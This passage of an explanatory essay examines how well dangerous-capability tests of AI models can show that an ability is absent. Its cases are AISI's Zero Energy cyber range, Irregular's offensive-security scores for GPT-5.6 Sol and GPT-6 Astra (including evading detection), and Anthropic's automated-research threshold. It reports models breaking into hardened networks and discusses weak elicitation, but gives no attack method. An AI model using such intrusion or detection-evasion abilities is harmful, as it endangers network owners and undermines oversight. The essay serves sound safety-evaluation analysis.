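It is less clear that Sol lacked the ability altogether. Twelve failures in a row, for instance, would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 22 percent under the same conditions. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a higher limit on how much text it could process and write, or different prompts. There was probably a real improvement from one model to the next, but weak elicitation of Sol could have exaggerated it.

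Partial scores from other tests suggest that Sol was already close in some respects. In AISI's comparison on The Last Ones, Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests the security of AI systems, compares Sol and GPT-6 Astra on short exercises that each involve a single skill:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
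|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

A tester would have thought Sol far from being able to break into a hardened network if they saw only its failures on Zero Energy, but close if they saw only its scores on single skills. All-or-nothing scoring can produce this contrast. But the single-skill exercises were not the steps of Zero Energy, so nobody could have used them to calculate when a model would solve it.

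Other results for Sol were less alarming. In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular found that success rates on attacks against current, widely used systems remained low, even though it counted only the best result among several kinds of supporting software. The earlier GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws that Sol found. Irregular therefore saw no sign that Sol had reached a new threshold.

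The Astra models' success on Zero Energy doesn't show whether either model could stay hidden on a network that people were defending. Evading detection would matter most against a security team, which Zero Energy did not have, and scores for that skill hardly improved between Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

Irregular and AISI also reached different conclusions about GPT-6 Astra. Irregular found that it did not succeed against fully hardened targets, while AISI found that it broke into a hardened network in every completed run. The targets differed, and the accidental foothold may have made AISI's target easier. But a company that had seen only the model's failures in Irregular's tests could easily have underestimated it.

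OpenAI's process worked in one respect. Its own tests identified the danger from Astra before release, and AISI found that its results supported the Critical rating. OpenAI also didn't rely on Sol's failure at Zero Energy when it released Sol, because the range was new. But the case shows that such a failure can be short-lived. OpenAI released Sol in July 2026 and was delaying Astra by early August. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

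Cheap runs could make future failures more informative, because testers could afford more of them. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, and if all 300 failed, the success rate under those conditions would probably be no higher than about 1 percent. Failed runs may cost more than successful ones, because a model that doesn't succeed keeps going until it reaches its limit.

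### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

A company can also decide to act before any model passes a test. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if a model can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

For the second route, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would otherwise have had, or two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, effective computation normally grows ninefold in a year, so twice the rate of progress would mean about 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

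*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. The company based the decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A document dated one day earlier stated that Anthropic did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the document concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

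In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the independent evaluator METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low. But METR thought an earlier warning might have been justified, because those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Relying on expectations directly addresses abilities that arrive soon after a test, because the company does not have to wait for a model to show them. It helps much less with hidden abilities, because a company that underestimates its current models may also underestimate the next ones. Expectations are also harder for outsiders to check than test results. METR had access to extensive unpublished data, but most readers of the filing did not.

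Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses this threshold. If a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk, Anthropic must have at least one outside reviewer examine the fuller version and publish comments. Anthropic itself decides whether a model meets the threshold, which it admits has been difficult to define in practice. In July 2026, it revised the definition to exclude cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep overall progress constant.

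### What can a test prove?

Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. AISI likewise describes its own results as "a floor, not a ceiling". If a model breaks into a network once, testers know it can. If it fails, they know only that the methods they tried did not work, and they cannot list every method someone might try later. A popular model also has far more users than testers, and the users have longer to experiment. Barnett and Thiergart concluded that developers should not rely on evaluations as their main way to keep AI safe.

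The argument is right that tests cannot prove a capability is absent. But almost any claim of absence has this weakness, and people still act sensibly on such claims when the search was thorough. An engineer who finds no cracks in a bridge has not proved that there are none. In the example above, tests that miss only 4 percent of capable models reduce the probability that a model has the capability from 20 percent to 1 percent. A more serious problem is that testers seldom have good evidence for a miss rate that low. Even a 1 percent probability may also be too high for a capability that could cause mass deaths.

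Some people therefore think that strong elicitation and a safety margin are enough. A company only has to draw more capability out of the model than the people who might realistically misuse it could, not rule out every conceivable method. It has considerable advantages over them because it can turn off refusals, fine-tune the model freely, hire specialists and spend a great deal on computing. If the model still falls far below the threshold, a less well-equipped attacker will probably not get it there either.

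This reasoning works best for closed models, whose developers can restrict access or withdraw them. It also depends on measuring the margin in the right units. Sol's success rate on Zero Energy was zero, which is no basis for predicting whether the next model would score zero or 100 percent. The number of steps a model completes, or how much help it needs, can show progress even when the success rate doesn't change. Someone still has to predict how many steps further the next model will get. Anthropic found it could not make that prediction with confidence when it gave up the sixfold buffer.

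Researchers have long disagreed about whether such predictions are possible. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022), most of them at Anthropic, pointed out that a model's overall loss falls predictably as developers increase its size, data and computation, but particular abilities can appear without warning. They also argued that because people can ask a language model for almost anything, it may have abilities that nobody has thought to test.

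Supporters of forecasting can argue that abilities look more predictable when researchers use many tasks and finer scores. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long the tasks take a human. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months, or grew about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

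Models have steadily become able to handle longer tasks, as forecast, but the pace has been faster than expected. AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts in 2026 and sees no sign that the acceleration is easing. A company could respond by assuming the fastest plausible trend. Hinted scaling laws may eventually give better forecasts for particular tasks. For now, a forecast can justify starting to prepare protections early, but it is weak grounds for delaying them.

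Others want evidence from inside the network. Their best example is the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, where a partial rule was forming long before the test score rose. Testers could in principle also use mechanistic evidence to determine whether a model that failed lacked the necessary knowledge or did not use it.

Anthropic's policy gives research on its models' internals a narrower role. The company plans to use this research in its alignment assessments, which examine how a model tends to behave, but the threshold for automated research does not depend on it. This caution is reasonable because Nanda and colleagues knew exactly what rule to look for, and nobody can write down a comparable rule for breaking into a company network.

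An internal sign of a dangerous ability would still be a good reason to test a model harder, but finding no sign would be much weaker evidence that the ability is absent. A researcher looking inside a model may miss an ability, just as a tester may by using the wrong prompt. Sivasankar, for example, could miss a forming rule by reading the numbers in the wrong order.
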